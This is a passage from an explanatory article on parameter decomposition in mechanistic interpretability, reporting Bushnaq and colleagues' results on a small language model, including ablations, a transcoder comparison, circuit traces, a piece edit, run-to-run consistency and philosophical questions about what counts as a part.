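The program could use up to 38,912 pieces but kept only 9,972. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) mattered for a given token. For comparison, each of the 24 matrices has a rank of up to 768, so writing them in full could take 18,432 rank-one pieces.

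Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One responds to the word *it*, and another to conjunctions such as *and* and *but*. In one test, researchers gave a language model several passages in which a piece mattered and one in which it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model did about as well with these pieces as with the features of standard transcoders, which are simple substitutes for a layer, trained to turn its inputs into its outputs. This held only after the researchers discarded importances below 0.1.

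How well the model still predicts text depends on what happens to the supposedly dispensable pieces:

| Pieces kept | Prediction error | Training the original model needed to reach this error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover matrices | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces in full, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

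The last column exaggerates the losses, because most of a model's training goes into the final small improvements. Even so, a model reduced to the pieces that supposedly matter loses much of what it learned.

Adversarial ablations do far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this damage by the KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original's, which is zero if the two are identical. A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8.

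| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With enough searching, then, the adversary can make the model much worse than uniform guessing by changing only pieces that the method considers dispensable.

Some of this damage may not count against the method. Suppose 100 idle mechanisms each add a little noise to a score, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels out, so it is reasonable to call all 100 unimportant. But an adversary that removes only the negative half shifts the score by 0.5. To limit this effect when they tested the finished pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues made the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that it couldn't tailor the values to the noise in one text. They think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust, but they don't know how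 much robustness is enough.

### Comparison with transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues used a kind of transcoder to find features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with parameter components by using each to replace all four layers of ordinary neurons in their small model. With similar numbers of active parts, the parameter components raised the model's prediction error less than standard transcoders did.

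That comparison favoured the pieces, though, because they were trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to copy one layer at a time. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the pieces lost their advantage. One set of transcoders raised the error by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the pieces.

But these transcoders were trained with every layer receiving the original model's activity. When each layer received the output of the substitutes before it, transcoders trained this way raised the error by roughly 2.9 to 3.5. The pieces raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42, whichever input the layers received. They were more reliable because they are parts of the original weights, not a new function trained to imitate those weights.

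Transcoders also tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones when researchers allow more features. But when Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972). This suggests that the number used depends more on the model and the training penalties than on how many pieces the researchers allow.

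### Attention across several heads

Each attention layer of the small model has six heads, which work in parallel. Researchers usually study each head as a separate part. One head in the second layer seems to have a clear function, since it places about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

The pieces suggest a different division, in which a pair of pieces spread across several heads produces most of the attention to recent tokens. A head attends to an earlier token when that token's key, a vector computed from its activity, matches the current token's query. The pair consists of one query piece and one key piece, which matter on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens respectively. When the researchers ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had relied on it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026),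 makes the general point that a network's architectural boundaries, such as those between layers, need not match its units of computation.

Some mechanisms remain untidy even when described in better units. Another query piece responds to verbs such as *is* and *seems*, but matters mainly when they follow *it*, *there* or *here*, as in "there is". It works with two overlapping key pieces. One responds to *it*, while the other responds most strongly to *there* but also to *here* and *it*. The *it* detector often links a verb to an unrelated *it* in an earlier sentence. This looks much like a kludge, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether a larger model would do better.

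### A pronoun and a bracket

The researchers also traced two predictions through the whole model. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives *her* a probability of 0.586 after *lost*. They searched for the fewest pieces that could make this prediction with everything else removed, and found only six. Some carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, while the others respond to *lost* and make a pronoun more likely.

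On their own, the six pieces gave *her* a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the full model. But when the adversary could restore any combination of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 pieces, and with these the probability was 0.443 even after the adversary restored others. The six pieces can produce the right word by themselves, but they don't explain how the model produces it while its other mechanisms are running. Many published circuits may have the same weakness, since researchers usually test them without an adversary.

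For "The prince lost his crown", the model needed 160 pieces, and 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence appeared again in the same positions. The model evidently reuses many of its pieces across sentences. The smallest set for *his* also contained six pieces, and when the researchers ran these alone on the princess sentence, the model predicted *his*. It may therefore predict male pronouns by default.

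The other case is a mathematical expression that opens with an angle bracket, followed by *u*, a comma and *v*. The model uses 158 pieces to give the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket forward to *v*. The third layer uses some of this information to attend specifically to an opening bracket or similar symbol. When the researchers ablated the pieces that write this layer's attention output at *v*, the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer the matching kind. The probability of an angle bracket fell to 0.02, while that of a round one rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

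This case also allows a small test of whether the effects of pieces combine predictably. Two pieces in the later layers contribute most directly to the closing bracket. Ablating one lowers the bracket's probability to 0.158, ablating the other lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The single ablations reduce the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by factors of 6.4 and 3.8. If the two effects were independent, they would multiply to reduce the odds by a factor of about 24. The actual factor is 25, so for this pair, at least, one can work out the joint effect from the separate ones.

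Most of the other 156 pieces in the bracket case have no such test, and a complete explanation would need one. Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs of how strongly each piece influences the others on a particular prompt, but these graphs don't specify the function that turns one piece's activity into another's, so nobody could calculate the model's prediction from the graph alone. Gauderis and colleagues warn that researchers can describe every part correctly and still fail to explain the whole if they have divided it badly. Measurements suggest that many pieces interact mostly with small groups of related pieces, which would make the missing functions easier to find, but the researchers call this evidence very preliminary.

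### Editing one piece

If a component has only one function, changing it should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. They found six components in one matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but mostly inactive when the same character appears elsewhere. They then changed one of these components, replacing the direction it writes with the direction for the letter *o*, to try to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces.

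The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. For comparison, the researchers trained small add-on matrices to make the same change. With 10 training examples, the matrices had smaller side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but larger ones across text in general. With 947 examples, their side effects were smaller on both measures. The hand edit needed no training examples of its own, and a person can see exactly what it changes. But the researchers say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

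### Whether the method could have failed

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. They say that without this kind of modularity, a network couldn't be decomposed into separate functional units. Their method always returns a set of pieces, just as a search for the highest Q always returns some division, so the existence of the pieces is no evidence that the model is modular. Evidence of modularity has to come from results that could have turned out differently.

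If every token needed most of the weights, the penalties would conflict, and training would have to keep thousands of pieces active or accept very poor predictions. Instead, the model needed about 205 pieces per token and still predicted text fairly well under random ablations, which is evidence that it uses its weights selectively. The evidence is weaker for the stricter claim that any combination of the other pieces can be removed, because adversarially chosen ablations can still destroy the model's predictions.

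A useful control would be to decompose a network that researchers have good reason to think isn't modular, such as one with shuffled weights. If it also needed only 2% of its pieces per token, with a similar loss of accuracy, the figure of 205 would be little evidence about what training produces. Researchers have shown that parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms from toy networks, but we can't infer from this how it behaves on a network without modules.

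The method could also fail by finding different pieces each time it is run. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it five times from different random starting points and matched each piece with the most similar one from another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average similarity was 0.48 for the directions that pieces write and 0.52 for those they read, up from about 0.13 for both before training. Whole pieces, which have to match in both the direction they read and the direction they write, averaged only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Standard transcoders were much more consistent across runs, at 0.61 to 0.81, but those trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44, slightly below the pieces' averages for single directions.

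The runs therefore find related pieces, but mostly not the same ones. This weakens some of the evidence that pieces don't split when the decomposition is larger. Only 2.7% of pieces in a smaller decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 57% of features for one type of transcoder. But a match required a similarity above 0.5, so the 2.7% may be low partly because many pieces had no match at all.

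### Parts relative to a behaviour

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have no single correct decomposition, because many could be equally faithful. Philosophers of science have a similar view of mechanisms in general. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that every network has one true decomposition in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. In their account, researchers first identify something to explain, such as a behaviour, and then look for the parts that produce it. For example, a car's starter motor is an important part of an explanation of how the engine starts, but matters only for its weight in an explanation of how the car takes corners.

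The pieces fit this description well. Their importance depends on which output the researchers want to preserve, so the search that kept 150 pieces for *her* could leave out others that were necessary for the rest of the sentence. It also depends on the text, since a piece that is dispensable throughout the training data might matter in a kind of text the data didn't include. Gauderis and colleagues likewise treat the faithfulness of an explanation as relative to a particular range of inputs.

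Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people to understand, predict and change a network's behaviour. By this standard, disagreement between runs doesn't by itself discredit the method. A doctor and an athletics coach can divide the same body differently and both be right, because they have different purposes. The five runs, however, had the same purpose and differed only in their random starting points. Comparing the directions of their pieces can't show whether the disagreement matters, but researchers could compare what the pieces lead them to predict when someone edits the model or gives it a new kind of text. If the predictions were the same, the choice between the runs would hardly matter. If they differed, at least some of the explanations would be wrong.

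Decomposing a large model this way would take a lot of computation. According to the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps explain. The decomposition also processed a quarter as much text as the model's training, so it probably took more computation than the training did. The researchers suggest that decomposing a model for only one kind of text could take much less. The resulting pieces would explain the model's behaviour on that text, but might not include mechanisms it uses on other text.
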